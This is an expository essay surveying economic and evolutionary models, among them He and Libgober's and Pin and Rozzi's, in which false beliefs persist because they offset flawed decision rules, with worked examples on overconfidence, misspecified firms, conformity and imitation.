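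Suppose an agent values every gain or loss of fitness at its square root, counting losses as negative. It is offered a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of gaining 81 units and a 90 per cent chance of losing 4. The gamble is worth 8.1 − 3.6 = 4.5 units on average, but the agent values it at 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.9 and refuses. If it treated the 10 per cent chance as 25 per cent, it would value the gamble at 0.25 × 9 − 0.75 × 2 = 0.75 and accept.

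For gambles of this form the correction can be exact. A gamble that gains x with probability p, and otherwise loses y, is worth taking when

[p/(1 − p)] × x > y.

Taking the square root of both sides doesn't change which is larger, so the agent decides correctly if it replaces the true odds with their square root. Odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 3, which turns a probability of 10 per cent into 25 per cent, and 90 per cent becomes 75 per cent. Psychologists find this pattern, which arises because a gamble with a rare prize is only worth considering if the prize is large, and the agent undervalues large prizes most.

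The same distortion is too small for some other choices. If the agent must choose between a certain gain of 9 and a 10 per cent chance of 100, it should gamble, because the gamble is worth 10 on average. But it values the certain gain at 3 and the gamble at 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, so it takes the certain gain. To choose the gamble, it would have to treat the 10 per cent chance as more than 30 per cent, which would make it too willing to take the first kind of gamble. The distorted probabilities still bring it closer to the right choice in both cases, and Herold and Netzer warn that correcting people's probabilities while leaving their values unchanged can make their choices worse.

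Jakub Steiner and Colin Stewart, in *Perceiving Prospects Properly* (2016), trace similar distortions to a different flaw, noise in perception. Suppose two options are both worth 10, and an agent independently perceives each as either 8 or 12 with equal chance. It picks the one that looks better. Three times out of four, at least one looks like 12, so the chosen option appears to be worth 11 on average. The agent therefore tends to overestimate what it chooses, even though its perceptions of each option are right on average. Steiner and Stewart find that the perceptions that best compensate for this error overweight small probabilities.

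Someone who weights a 10 per cent chance as if it were 25 per cent may still say that the chance is 10 per cent. On the as-if reading, she has a false belief. If beliefs are real parts of a mind, however, she may have a true belief and use it in an unusual way. Neither theory depends on which description is right.

### A good rule that produces superstitions

False beliefs can also persist without doing any good, because they come from a way of learning that usually works well. Compte (2023), in *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs*, asks why some maternity nurses believe that more babies are born at full moon, even though they have plenty of chances to learn otherwise.

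Compte's agent is deciding between two theories but has only a few mental states to track the evidence. With five states, numbered from −2 to 2, she starts at 0 and moves up a step for each piece of evidence that favours the first theory and down a step for each that favours the second, but she can't move past either end. She notices which theory the evidence favours but not how strongly, though she can ignore evidence that is too weak. In state s, her odds on the first theory are her initial odds multiplied by d^s, where d measures how much she trusts her own record.

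Selection, or some other process that improves welfare, adjusts both d and the strength below which she ignores evidence, but it can fit them only to the average problem she faces. Ignoring weak evidence helps with most problems, because such evidence would push her belief up and down almost at random and crowd out better evidence.

Suppose a ward is busy on 10 per cent of nights, and the nurse wonders whether the figure is 30 per cent at full moon. A busy full moon is three times as likely if the moon has an effect, and a quiet one is about 1.3 times (0.9/0.7) as likely if it has none. If she ignores evidence weaker than 1.5 to 1, she registers only the busy full moons, which all count in favour of an effect. In ten years she will see about twelve of them even if the moon has no effect. With d equal to 3, her probability for a lunar effect rises from 10 to 50 per cent. If she followed Bayes'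 rule, her odds on a lunar effect would instead fall by more than two thirds after ten full moons, one of them busy.

The belief is therefore most likely to mislead when the evidence for a theory is rare and striking and the evidence against it is common and weak. In Compte's model the two mistakes can be equally harmful, whereas in error management the bias exists because one mistake does more harm than the other. Someone who understood that she would notice only coincidences could discount them, and Compte expects people to do this more when the stakes are high.

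Looking at the evidence in larger batches also helps. If the nurse reviewed twelve full moons at a time, three or more busy ones would favour a lunar effect. If there were no such effect, only about 11 per cent of her reviews would favour one, while 66 per cent would give her evidence against it that was strong enough to register.

Here selection favours the rule, not the superstition. In McKay and Dennett's terms, the nurse's belief is a tolerated limitation. The explanation also assumes that she cannot adjust d to the problem, which is more plausible for a question she rarely thinks about than for one that affects her work every day.

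### Overconfidence in contests

McKay and Dennett thought flattering beliefs about oneself were the best candidates for false beliefs that selection favours for their effects. Dominic Johnson and James Fowler's *The evolution of overconfidence* (2011) models how such a belief could benefit its holder in a contest. Two individuals can each claim a prize worth r. If only one claims it, she gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger takes the prize. Each claims the prize if she thinks she is stronger, but she overestimates or underestimates the other's strength by a fixed amount, with equal probability.

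A slight overconfidence matters only in encounters where a person with an accurate view of herself would just have held back. These are of two kinds, and for a very small bias they are equally common:

- She has overestimated a rival who is really weaker. If she now claims, she always gets the prize, and she has to fight for it half the time. Her average gain is r − c/2.
- She has underestimated a rival who is stronger by slightly more than the usual error. The rival always claims too, so she fights and loses c.

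The net gain from the two kinds of encounter is r − 3c/2, so overconfidence is advantageous when the prize is worth more than one and a half times the cost of a fight. With a prize of 10 and a cost of 4, overconfidence gains 8 in the first kind of encounter and loses 4 in the second, a net gain of 4, but raising the cost to 8 reduces the gain to 6 and increases the loss to 8, a net loss of 2.

The overconfident person gains because weaker rivals sometimes leave the prize unclaimed. She doesn't scare them off, since they don't know how strong she thinks she is. A person with an accurate view of her strength could get the same benefit by claiming valuable prizes even when she thought she was slightly weaker. Overconfidence helps in this model because the rule "claim if I am stronger" doesn't depend on the value of the prize or the harm from a fight, and selection can't change the rule. Here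 too, a false belief makes up for a poor decision rule.

### A false belief as a commitment

In a market with two firms, a false belief can raise a firm's profit even if the firm has no other fault. Suppose the price is 14 minus the two firms' total output, and each unit costs 2 to make. If both firms know this and choose their outputs at the same time, the Nash equilibrium is 4 units each, for a profit of 16 each. If one firm could commit to producing 6, its rival's best reply would be to produce 3, and the first firm would make 18. Without a commitment this doesn't work, because the rival knows that if it produced 3, the first firm would rather produce 4.5 than 6.

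A mistaken belief can take the place of the commitment. In He and Libgober's example, each extra unit lowers the price by 1. A firm has a fixed belief about this figure, which may be wrong, and infers the general level of demand from the prices it sees. The table shows what happens when one mistaken firm enters a market where its rivals know the true figure and can recognise the newcomer.

| Believed fall in price per unit | Its output | Rival's output | Its profit | Rival's profit |
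|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.75 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 17.3 | 13.0 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

The firm that believes the slope is 0.5 sees a price of 5 when total output is 9, so it concludes that the price would be 9.5 if nobody produced anything, when it would really be 14. Given those two beliefs, producing 6 units seems best to it, and the price it sees is the price it expects. Its errors about the slope and the level of demand together lead it to produce exactly what a firm able to commit itself would choose.

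The gain comes at the rival's expense, so it shrinks as the error spreads. If selection led all firms to believe in 0.5, each would produce 4.8 and make only 11.5, compared with the 16 they made when everyone knew the truth. A firm that knew the truth still could not take over, because it would make about 10.2 against such rivals.

Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel showed in 2007 that this also happens outside markets. In almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's payoffs, some degree of distortion benefits the player if others can observe it. Yuval Heller and Eyal Winter, in *Biased-Belief Equilibrium* (2020), apply the same idea to beliefs about what the opponent will do. Each player misjudges the other's strategy in a fixed way and plays the best response to the strategy they wrongly expect. The players are in equilibrium if neither could gain by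 having a different bias.

### What rivals can see

Rivals who cannot tell the mistaken firm from the others go on producing 4. The firm that believes in 0.5 then settles at about 5.3 units and earns 14.2, less than the 16 it would earn if it knew the truth. He and Libgober show that this holds more generally when everyone always plays the same game and knows how others play. Both kinds of player then face the same opponents, and the one who knows the truth already makes the best reply to them. He and Libgober expect their main results to hold if players recognise each other often enough.

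Acemoglu and Yildiz report that earlier work by Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya and by Ok and Vega-Redondo reached the same conclusion, that selection leads back to Nash equilibrium when players cannot observe each other's preferences. Those who think irrationality works as a commitment therefore need to explain how others can detect it. The economist Robert Frank has argued that it is partly visible to others, for instance when a person is clearly the sort who takes revenge whatever the consequences. A rival might also infer a firm's bias from its past behaviour.

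Acemoglu and Yildiz raise a further difficulty. Even if rivals can see what a firm believes, they can't see how it will act on that belief. If a firm appeared to believe in 0.5 and its rival therefore cut back to 3, the firm could ignore its belief, produce 4.5 and make 20.25 instead of 18. In Acemoglu and Yildiz's own example, a visible misperception raises a player's payoff from 1 to 2, but a mutant who has the misperception and acts against it gets 3. Once such mutants spread, opponents have no reason to give way, and the payoff returns to 1.

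The advantage in the two-firm market therefore depends on the assumption that firms always do what seems best to them. The models of Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, of Heller and Winter, and of He and Libgober all include this assumption. It may be reasonable for real people, if acting against their beliefs is difficult or shows in their faces. But then the commitment comes as much from the fixed link between belief and action as from the belief.

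One kind of false belief, which hides information that would harm everyone, survives even when that link can evolve. In another of Acemoglu and Yildiz's games, two players get 3 each if they cooperate. Half the time, one of them could get 5 by cheating, and the other would lose 5. If both notice the temptation, the second player refuses to cooperate and both get 0. If neither can perceive it, they cooperate every time. A mutant that acted against its perceptions would gain nothing, because it couldn't tell when to cheat, and cheating every time would bring only 2.5 on average. This result also requires that players can observe each other's perceptions.

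### Why it can pay to learn from a false model

A firm could also commit itself through a belief that it never revises. He and Libgober describe an "illusion of control", in which a player thinks the outcome depends only on its own action. In the two-firm market, a firm with this illusion would believe that the price is always 8 minus half of its own output. It would produce 6, see the price of 5 that it expected, and make 18.

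This belief fails when demand changes. Suppose that demand is strong in half of all periods, when the price is 26 minus total output instead of 14 minus total output. Firms that know the truth earn 16 in a weak period and 64 in a strong one, or 40 on average. The firm with the unchanging belief still produces 6 in strong periods and averages 36. The firm that believes in a slope of 0.5 is wrong in both kinds of period, but it learns from prices when demand is higher and produces 12. It earns 18 in a weak period and 72 in a strong one, or 45 on average.

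Some other fixed belief might do well in this market. He and Libgober give conditions under which no fixed belief can, although a false model that allows learning still beats the truth. *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (He and Libgober, 2020), an earlier version of the work, includes a game with two equally likely situations in which players who know the truth get an average payoff of 0.35. For any mutant with a single fixed belief, there is an equilibrium in which it gets at most 0.325. A mutant that learns which of two false models fits better averages 0.4, even though both models assume that its opponent's choice makes no difference.

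### Firms that misjudge what their rivals know

The same version applies the theory to a bias that psychologists have found in people. Demand varies from day to day, and each of two firms receives a private forecast before choosing its output. The forecasts resemble each other, partly because they share some errors. A firm with projection bias overestimates how closely its rival's forecast matches its own, while a firm with correlation neglect underestimates it. Both kinds of firm estimate today's demand correctly from their own forecast, but each has to learn how strongly output affects the price from the prices it sees.

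Suppose that each unit of the firms' average output lowers the price by 1. On days with a good forecast, a firm with projection bias produces 40. It assumes that its rival has seen much the same forecast and is producing 36, but the rival actually averages 24 on such days. The price is therefore 32 below what it would be with no output, and the firm attributes this to an average output of 38. It concludes that each unit lowers the price by only 32/38, or about 0.84. After many such days, it underestimates how much output lowers the price, so it produces more aggressively. Correlation neglect has the opposite effect. The firm expects too little output from its rival, finds the price lower than it expected, and becomes too cautious.

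Which error gains depends on whom the firms meet:

- If firms meet at random and nearly all of them know the truth, a small amount of projection bias brings higher profits than the truth. The aggressive firm's rivals recognise it and cut back. Too much of the bias makes it overproduce and can cancel the gain.
- If firms meet only their own kind, correlation neglect gains, because two cautious firms keep the price high for each other.

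In the simpler market with known demand, a cautious firm does well only if its rival is cautious too. If both firms believe that each unit lowers the price by 2, when it actually lowers it by 1, each produces 3 and makes 18. If only one firm believes this and its rival knows the truth, the mistaken firm produces 2.4, the rival produces 4.8, and the mistaken firm makes only 11.5.

These gains come entirely from the second mistake, about prices. Misjudging the rival's forecast has the opposite direct effect, because a firm that thinks its rival shares its good news expects more competition and so produces less. The effect through prices is stronger when firms have to learn how output affects prices. If firms already know this, only the direct effect remains, and neither bias keeps its advantage. He and Libgober (2025) state in *Higher-Order Beliefs and (Mis)learning from Prices* that exaggerating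 the similarity of forecasts helps firms that still have to learn how prices respond and harms those that already know. Knowing only that a firm has projection bias is therefore not enough to tell whether selection would favour it.

### When a false model fails if rare but holds if common

These agents learn from their encounters, so their beliefs depend on how many others share their model. In a game from He and Libgober, two players each invest either 1 (low) or 2 (high). Each gets her own investment multiplied by the total, minus 5.5 if she invested high. If both invest low, each gets 2, and if both invest high, each gets 2.5. If only one invests high, she gets 0.5 and the other gets 3. Players who know these payoffs always invest low.

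Others wrongly believe that returns are the total investment multiplied by some number, minus 6, and they estimate the number from experience. When they are rare, they nearly always meet low investors. They then estimate the number at 3, which makes high investment look worthwhile, so they invest high and get 0.5 while everyone else gets 2. When they are common, they mostly meet each other. They then estimate the number at 2.5, which leads them to invest high with each other and low with anyone else. They get 2.5, while a newcomer who knows the truth gets 2.

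Neither model can invade a population that holds the other. As He and Libgober prove, a reversal this strong cannot happen between agents with fixed beliefs. Such a false model would first have to become common for some other reason, such as chance in a small population.

Partial sorting can help false beliefs too. In a third game, players who know the truth get 0.25. Players with a certain false model get only 0.2 against them, but those meetings make them optimistic enough to cooperate with each other, for 0.4 each. They do better than the players who know the truth if at least about a quarter of their meetings are with each other. If more than about 56 per cent are, most of their evidence comes from their own cooperation, and it can make them too pessimistic to cooperate.

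### Which false models resist mutation?

A false model has no such advantage when there are no other players to respond to it. According to He and Libgober, an agent acting alone with a correct model does at least as well in the long run as one with a false model, except where the agent cannot tell from the evidence which belief is true. Behaving well can keep an agent from seeing the evidence against a false belief. In the short run the comparison is less clear, since an agent who considers the truth along with many other possibilities may learn more slowly than one with a narrower, false model.

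In *Which misspecifications persist?* (2023), Drew Fudenberg and Giacomo Lanzani study how false models last under these conditions. Each generation of agents learns from the results of the one before, and models that lead to better choices become more common. Fudenberg and Lanzani then introduce mutants whose model includes every possibility in the existing one and a few more. The mutants adopt whichever belief best fits the evidence, but a belief that fits slightly better may not lead to a better choice.

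Small mutations may not be enough for selection to correct a false model. The animal that could never put the chance of a leopard below 0.75 is an example. A mutant that could go as low as 0.7 would do so, because the true chance is one in six, but it would still flee. With the payoffs from the first table and no warning signal, it would stay put only if it could put the chance below 0.5. A mutation that lowers the limit by less than this makes the animal's belief more accurate without changing how many offspring it leaves, so selection does not favour it.

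He and Libgober consider a different kind of mutation, which replaces the existing beliefs instead of adding to them. They find that when players know how others play, a correct model is never certain to lose to one that only adds possibilities, because the mutants can learn the truth and then behave like everyone else. An invader is certain to displace the correct model only if it rules out something that the correct model allows. The firm that believes the slope is 0.5 does this, because it never considers the true slope of 1. Its false belief need not arise in one step, because among firms that know the truth, even a slight underestimate of the slope brings a slightly higher profit. The misinformed animal, by contrast, gains nothing unless a single mutation takes its estimate from three in four to below one half.

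## Conformity and anticonformity as corrections of a false belief

The mistaken firms gained because their rivals responded to them. Other people's behaviour can also help a mistaken agent when it doesn't affect her payoff, because it carries information she lacks. If she misjudges how much work is worth doing, a wish to do as her neighbours do can bring her closer to the right amount. Pin and Rozzi work out how strong that wish should be, and an extension of their formula shows when she would do better to want to differ from her neighbours.

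### The best amount of conformity

Suppose that students choose how many hours a week to study. A student's payoff depends only on her own hours, x, and on a number a that reflects how much she gains from studying:

payoff = C − (a − x)²,

where C is a constant. She does best by studying exactly a hours. A misinformed student believes that the number is b, and also acts as if it were valuable to study about as much as her peers, whose average is S. Her conformity weight, w, is the share of her utility that depends on closeness to this average. She maximises

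(1 − w)[C − (b − x)²] + w[C − (x − S)²].

This is highest when (1 − w)(b − x) = w(x − S), which gives

x = (1 − w)b + wS.

Her hours are therefore a weighted average of what she believes is best and what her peers do. Setting x equal to a and solving for w gives the weight at which she studies the right amount:

w = (b − a)/(b − S).

Pin and Rozzi's numerical example has two groups, which can be thought of as arts and science students. The best amount of study is 10 hours for arts students and 12 for science students, but misinformed arts students think it is 5 and misinformed science students think it is 15. Everyone's peers are half arts and half science students, so if they all study the right amount, the peer average S is 11. The best weight on S is (5 − 10)/(5 − 11) = 5/6 for the misinformed arts students and (15 − 12)/(15 − 11) = 3/4 for the misinformed science students. The arts students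 then study 5/6 + 55/6 = 10 hours and the science students 15/4 + 33/4 = 12. Both groups choose correctly while still believing that the best amounts are 5 and 15 hours.

The number of students who know the truth doesn't affect these weights, because informed and misinformed students study the same hours. The exact formula depends on the squared loss, but Pin and Rozzi show that for a broad class of single-peaked payoffs, a student's hours move steadily from b towards S as her weight rises. Some weight between 0 and 1 is therefore right whenever the truth lies between b and S.

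### When the truth lies elsewhere

The truth may not lie between the two. The table gives the best weight for an arts student in three situations.

| Best hours (a) | Believed best (b) | Peer average (S) | Best weight (w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 11 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 15 | 11 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 11 | 12 | −1 |

If she thinks that 15 hours is best, her peers lie between her belief and the truth. Copying them fully brings her down only to 11. To reach 10 she would need a weight of 1.25, which means she would want to move away from what she thinks is best. Pin and Rozzi allow only weights from 0 to 1, so in their model she copies her peers and still studies too much. Misinformed arts students also raise the average they copy. If half the arts students know the truth and every science student studies 12 hours, the average settles at 11.33 instead of 11. The misinformed then lose about 1.8 units,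 compared with 25 without any conformity.

In the last row, the student's belief lies between the truth and her peers, so any conformity makes her choice worse. With Pin and Rozzi's limits, her best weight is 0, and she studies 11 hours. Extending the formula to negative weights gives −1, and she studies 2 × 11 − 12 = 10 hours. A negative weight is anticonformity, a desire to differ from her peers, and here it cancels her error.

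Anticonformity is a fragile correction if her belief never changes. Suppose that studying becomes more useful for everyone, so that the best number of hours for her rises to 12 and her peers' average rises to 14. She still believes that 11 is best, so she now studies 22 − 14 = 8 hours and loses 16 units. If she had no concern for her peers, she would study 11 hours and lose only 1 unit.

The correction is much more reliable if her peers caused the false belief. Suppose she gives their example too much credit, so she always believes that the best number of hours is halfway between her own best hours, a, and her peers' average, S. If a is 10 and S is 12, she believes 11 is best. If S rises to 14 and a stays at 10, her belief rises to 12, and a weight of −1 leads her to study 24 − 14 = 10 hours, which is still right. In general, if her belief has moved a fraction m of the way from the truth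 to her peers' average, a weight of −m/(1 − m) corrects it exactly, whatever her peers do. A taste for being different could therefore help people who are too easily persuaded.

No weight can help a student whose false belief equals the peer average, because she would study b hours however much she cared about conforming.

### How selection could find the weight

A misinformed arts student gains from every small correction, whereas the misinformed animal with the leopards needed a large change in belief before its behaviour improved. If she has no concern for her peers, she studies 5 hours and loses 25 units. A weight of 1/2 on that concern raises her hours to 8 and reduces the loss to 4, and at 5/6 she loses nothing. A weight of 1 would raise her hours to 11, for a loss of 1.

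The same comparison explains why the weight is evolutionarily stable. If nearly all misinformed arts students have a weight of 5/6, a few newcomers with another weight barely change the peer average, so the established students still study almost exactly 10 hours. The newcomers study a different amount and therefore earn less. Pin and Rozzi prove this for any best weight strictly between 0 and 1, but only against newcomers with the same false belief.

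A larger error requires more conformity to correct, as long as the truth lies between the student's belief and what their peers do. An arts student who thought that 9 hours was best would need to put a weight of only 1/2 on conformity, while one who thought that studying was pointless would need 10/11.

The best weight also depends on homophily, the tendency to mix with people like oneself. If nine tenths of an arts student's peers were arts students, S would be 10.2, and her best weight would rise from 0.83 to 0.96. For a misinformed science student in the same position, it would rise from 0.75 to 0.94. The weight rises because peers who resemble a student are a better guide to what is best for her. She studies the right amount in either case. This result requires everyone else to choose correctly too. If some groups do not, more mixing within a group can change the behaviour that others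 copy, and the best weight may rise or fall.

### Why experience may not correct the belief

The student may never notice her mistake. Pin and Rozzi show that when the misinformed students' weights are exactly right, they are in a self-confirming equilibrium, where everyone does what is best according to their own beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts those beliefs. Pin and Rozzi compare these students to astronomers who made accurate predictions using Ptolemy's false theory of the heavens.

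*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) gives the more familiar example of an imaginary tribe whose members perform a ritual every morning because they think the sun would not rise without it. The sun always rises, so they conclude they are right. If they skipped the ritual one morning, they would discover their error. The ritual takes effort, so selection would favour anyone who stopped, whereas the misinformed student loses nothing by her belief.

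Whether she would discover the truth by experimenting depends on what her conformity is. Pin and Rozzi call it a preference, but they also say that these agents believe their peers' behaviour affects their payoff. Suppose that it is a belief. The student then expects a total payoff that includes a benefit from matching her peers. With a weight of 5/6 and a peer average of 11, her expected payoff works out as

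C′ − 5 − (10 − x)²,

where C′ is her estimate of the constant. She doesn't know the true constant, so she can settle on a figure 5 units too high. Her predictions will then be correct however many hours she tries. She holds two false beliefs, one about what she gains from studying and one about what she gains from matching others, and together they fit all the evidence.

If her conformity is instead a taste, and she knows it, she would discover her error if she experimented. She would expect a cut from 10 hours to 8 to raise her payoff from studying by 16 units, because 8 is closer to the 5 hours she thinks best, but her payoff would actually fall by 4. She is therefore least likely to discover the false belief when another false belief compensates for it.

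Even then, a change in her peers' behaviour could reveal it. If S rose from 11 to 13 while her own gains from studying stayed the same, she would raise her hours to 11.67. She would expect the change to lose her 3.9 units, but it would lose her only 2.8. A student whose best weight lies outside the range from 0 to 1 could discover the error more easily. The one who copies her peers at 11.33 hours, for instance, would find that she gained more by studying less.

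### Could a true belief do better?

A student who knows that 10 hours is best, and doesn't care what others do, does exactly as well as the misinformed student with a conformity weight of 5/6. Selection therefore favours neither over the other while conditions stay the same. A true belief could not spread by itself among students with that weight, because it would raise a student's hours to 10.83 and leave her 0.7 units worse off. The conformity weight is thus another second-best adaptation that preserves the false belief it corrects for.

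The conformist and the informed student no longer do equally well when the peer average changes for reasons unrelated to them. The conformist loses 2.8 units when S rises from 11 to 13, while the informed student loses nothing. If watching other people took time or effort, that would also favour the informed student. Pin and Rozzi calculate that a misinformed student would pay up to (b − a)², the square of her error, to learn her peers' average instead of simply studying b hours. This is 25 for the arts students and 9 for the science students, and it equals their actual gain from following their peers. A seller who charged each group that full amount would take the whole gain, leaving the misinformed no better off than if they had acted on their false beliefs alone.

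Selection could also have used a simpler correction. If a misinformed arts student enjoyed studying for its own sake, at 10 units of utility per hour, she would study the right amount without any interest in her peers. The better correction depends on how the world changes. If only her peers' hours change, the fixed taste keeps her at 10, which is still best for her. If studying becomes more useful for everyone, so that her own best hours rise to 12 and S rises to 13, the fixed taste still keeps her at 10, for a loss of 4, while the conformist moves to 11.67 and loses only 0.1. One would therefore expect conformity rather than a fixed taste where what is best for one person usually changes along with what is best for her neighbours. Pin and Rozzi's model has no such changes, so it cannot explain why selection would favour conformity over other ways to make the student work harder.

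Pin and Rozzi connect their results to evidence that adolescents are more open to peer influence when they are less sure of their own preferences, and that consumers follow their peers most closely when a product is new. Both findings fit the idea that people rely on others when they know little about what suits them, but they fit the model less well. The misinformed student is confident in a false belief about what she gains from studying, and in equilibrium her experience gives her no reason to change it. If peer influence fades with age because people learn about themselves, something must disturb the equilibrium that preserves their errors in the model.

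### Wanting as much as the neighbours have

People often care less about how much they consume than about whether others consume more. Samuelson (2004) argues in *Information-Based Relative Consumption Effects* that selection could build this concern into preferences to compensate for incomplete information about the environment.

Suppose that searching farther from home raises an animal's fitness by 2 units in a good year and lowers it by 2 in a bad one. Four years in ten are good, but the animal can't tell which kind of year it is in. Its neighbour is well fed in 80 per cent of good years and 20 per cent of bad ones. By Bayes' rule, seeing a well-fed neighbour raises the probability of a good year from 0.4 to 0.73, so the animal should search. Seeing a hungry neighbour lowers it to 0.14, so the animal should stay at home.

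An animal that sees no connection between how well fed its neighbour is and the state of the world will always stay at home, since it expects to lose 0.4 units by searching. But if it hates having less than its neighbour, and this makes searching worth an extra unit of utility when the neighbour is well fed, it will search in exactly the right cases. It will then gain 0.4 units a year on average, as much as an animal that drew the correct inference. Envy corrects for the false belief here, as the dislike of tall grass did for the animal that misread its surroundings.

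The misinformed student and the envious animal both use information in others' behaviour without recognising it as information. The student's conformity offsets her false belief about her own gains. The envious animal may be right about everything except what its neighbour's meals indicate. If it learned to draw that inference but stayed envious, it would count the same evidence twice and sometimes search when the evidence was too weak to justify it.

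### Imitating people who have imitated each other

Learning from others becomes harder when they have also learned from others. Suppose the best action equals the sum of everyone's private signals, each a separate piece of evidence. (Under Bayes' rule, independent evidence adds up this way if one measures belief by the logarithm of the odds.) Two people act in each round, after seeing the actions from all earlier rounds. Every signal happens to be 1.

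Two people act in each round, and each person's signal is 1. In round one, each has only her own signal, so both choose 1. In round two, each adds her own signal to the two actions she has seen, so both choose 3. A person in round three has seen the actions 1, 1, 3 and 3. If she treats each action as that person's own signal and adds them up, she gets 8. The correct total is 4, because only four people have acted. Each 3 already includes both signals from round one, so she has counted those signals three times.

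The correct method is to add the actions from round two and subtract those from round one, which gives 3 + 3 − 1 − 1 = 4. The round-one actions are subtracted because the people in round two saw them and took them into account. If one person in round one had chosen 2 instead of 1 and the people in round two had still chosen 3, their own signals must have been 0, and the correct total would be 3. So for given choices in round two, a higher choice in round one is evidence for a lower total, even though the person who made it had evidence for a high number.

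Eyster and Rabin (2014), in *Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful*, call this anti-imitation and show that rational people must do it in most natural arrangements. The exception is single file, where one person acts at a time and sees everybody before her. The latest action then contains all the earlier information, so she should copy that action and ignore the rest. They also prove that in every arrangement, a rational person imitates on net at most one of the people she observes. In the example with two people per round, the weights are plus one, plus one, minus one and minus one, which sum to zero.

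Naive imitation becomes more extreme with each round. After including her own signal, a naive person chooses 9 in round three, and if everyone is naive, people choose 27 in round four. The correct choices are 5 and 7. The firms with correlation neglect also ignored what people's information has in common, though in their case the mistake could raise profits.

In this example, a distaste for following the crowd would make the error from naive imitation worse. The naive person in round three believes that 9 is best. The average of the actions she has seen is 2, and the right choice is 5, which lies between the two. By the formula for the students, she needs a *positive* conformity weight of 4/7. Naive imitation has moved her belief well past the actions she imitated, and a wish to stay close to her peers moves her choice back toward theirs. Anti-imitation is a way of drawing inferences from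 particular people's actions, and does not require any desire to be different.

No fixed weight would correct a naive person in every case. If everyone in round three had chosen correctly, she would need a weight of 3/4 in round four. If the two signals in round one had cancelled out, there would have been nothing to count twice, and she would need no correction. Selection could do better by improving her inference, but she would then have to understand who had seen whom.

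### Using the consensus to interpret evidence

Conformity can also affect how much people trust the evidence they receive. In *An Evolutionary Analysis of Narrative Selection*, Innocenti and Rozzi (2026) model people, such as investors, who repeatedly receive good or bad news and judge how likely it is that a firm is doing well. Some know how reliable the news is. Others choose each time whether to treat it as less reliable or more reliable than it is. Conformists choose whichever brings their belief closer to the average belief in the population, and anticonformists choose the other.

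Suppose a conformist can treat news as either 55 or 80 per cent reliable, the average belief is 0.65, and good news arrives. If she started at 0.60, she would move to 0.65 or 0.86, so she treats the news as 55 per cent reliable. If she started at 0.40, she would move to 0.45 or 0.73, so she treats the same news as 80 per cent reliable. She gives evidence less weight when it would take her too far past the others and more weight when she is behind them, but she never ignores it.

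An investor is more likely to survive if their belief is close to the real probability that the firm does well. In the basic version of the model, the firm's performance is drawn afresh in every period, but investors accumulate old news as if it all concerned one lasting state. If the firm does well 60 per cent of the time, even an investor who knows exactly how reliable the news is will tend to become almost certain of success, although the accurate belief is 0.6. Staying near the average belief protects conformists from this error, because selection keeps the average useful by removing the investors whose beliefs are least accurate.

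Innocenti and Rozzi's analysis implies that conformity is a handicap when the outcome is certain, because an extreme belief is then correct and the average belief is too moderate. In their simulations, conformists still had the largest share of the population in every version of the model. All the other types also survived. Among them, people who lean towards the assumption that fits their existing beliefs did better when outcomes were predictable, and people who lean the other way did better when outcomes were uncertain.

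Conformity prevails here over people who have correct beliefs about the news but an incorrect model of the world. None of the types understands that the firm's performance is drawn anew each time. Someone who did could estimate how often the firm does well from the share of good news and would not need a consensus to restrain her.

### Do people copy majorities selectively?

Researchers in cultural evolution, who study how behaviours spread by learning, use "conformist" in a narrower sense. A learner has a conformist bias if she adopts the most common option with a probability greater than its share of the population. If 60 per cent of people wear black shirts, her copying is unbiased if she picks one with a probability of 60 per cent and conformist if she does so with a probability of 90 per cent. A learner with an anticonformist bias adopts a common option with a probability lower than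 its share.

Unbiased copying leaves each option's share unchanged on average, but according to *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change*, even a weak conformist bias eventually makes the most common option universal. With a moderately strong bias, a majority of 60 per cent grows to 69 per cent after one generation of learners, 84 after two and 96 after three.

A person with correct beliefs can show this bias. Suppose two options are equally likely to be better, and each of ten people has independently picked the better one with probability 0.6. If six chose A and four chose B, the odds that A is better are (0.6/0.4)², or 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69 per cent. If 60 people out of 100 chose A, the probability is above 99.9 per cent. The same majority share is much better evidence in a larger group, provided people chose independently. If they copied one another, the calculation exaggerates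 the evidence, and relying on it repeats the naive imitator's mistake.

In *The when and who of social learning and conformist transmission*, Muthukrishna, Morgan and Henrich (2016) tested whether people's copying of others depends on the circumstances. Participants at a Canadian university saw between two and six lines for three seconds and tried to pick the longest. They then saw what the others in their group of 5 to 11 people had chosen, and answered again for money. The analysis covered 74 people.

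When there are more options, the same share of the group choosing one of them is better evidence for it. If people chose at random, half of them would pick any given line out of two, but only a sixth would pick any given line out of six. Participants responded to this difference, changing their answers a little over 10 per cent of the time with two lines and almost 30 per cent with six. For a participant to be as likely as not to choose a line, 75 per cent of the others had to choose it when there were two lines, but only 35 per cent when there were six.

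A second experiment used pairs of lines and replaced some of the displayed choices with random ones, at a rate the participants knew. They changed their answers about 16 per cent of the time when every displayed choice was real and 11 per cent when 40 per cent were random, so they adjusted only a little for the lost information. Participants with higher intelligence test scores relied slightly less on others overall. The conformist bias was strongest among those with the lowest and the highest scores, which Muthukrishna and colleagues interpret as a sign that the highest scorers used it strategically.

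It is less clear that this copying was conformist in the strict sense of copying the majority disproportionately. Muthukrishna and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each person's choices and classified 97 per cent of participants in the first experiment as conformist because their curves were steep enough. But with two lines, the fitted curve implies that a participant who saw 80 per cent of the others choose a line would choose it with a probability of only 59 per cent. This is partly because people also relied on their own eyes, and because the fit left out cases where a participant chose the same line before and after seeing the others' choices. Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016) use simulations in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures* to show that an S-shaped curve can appear even without conformist copying. *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity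 but Not for Hyper-Conformity* reports no disproportionate copying in an experiment in an everyday setting, where people chose between writing and drawing on cards.

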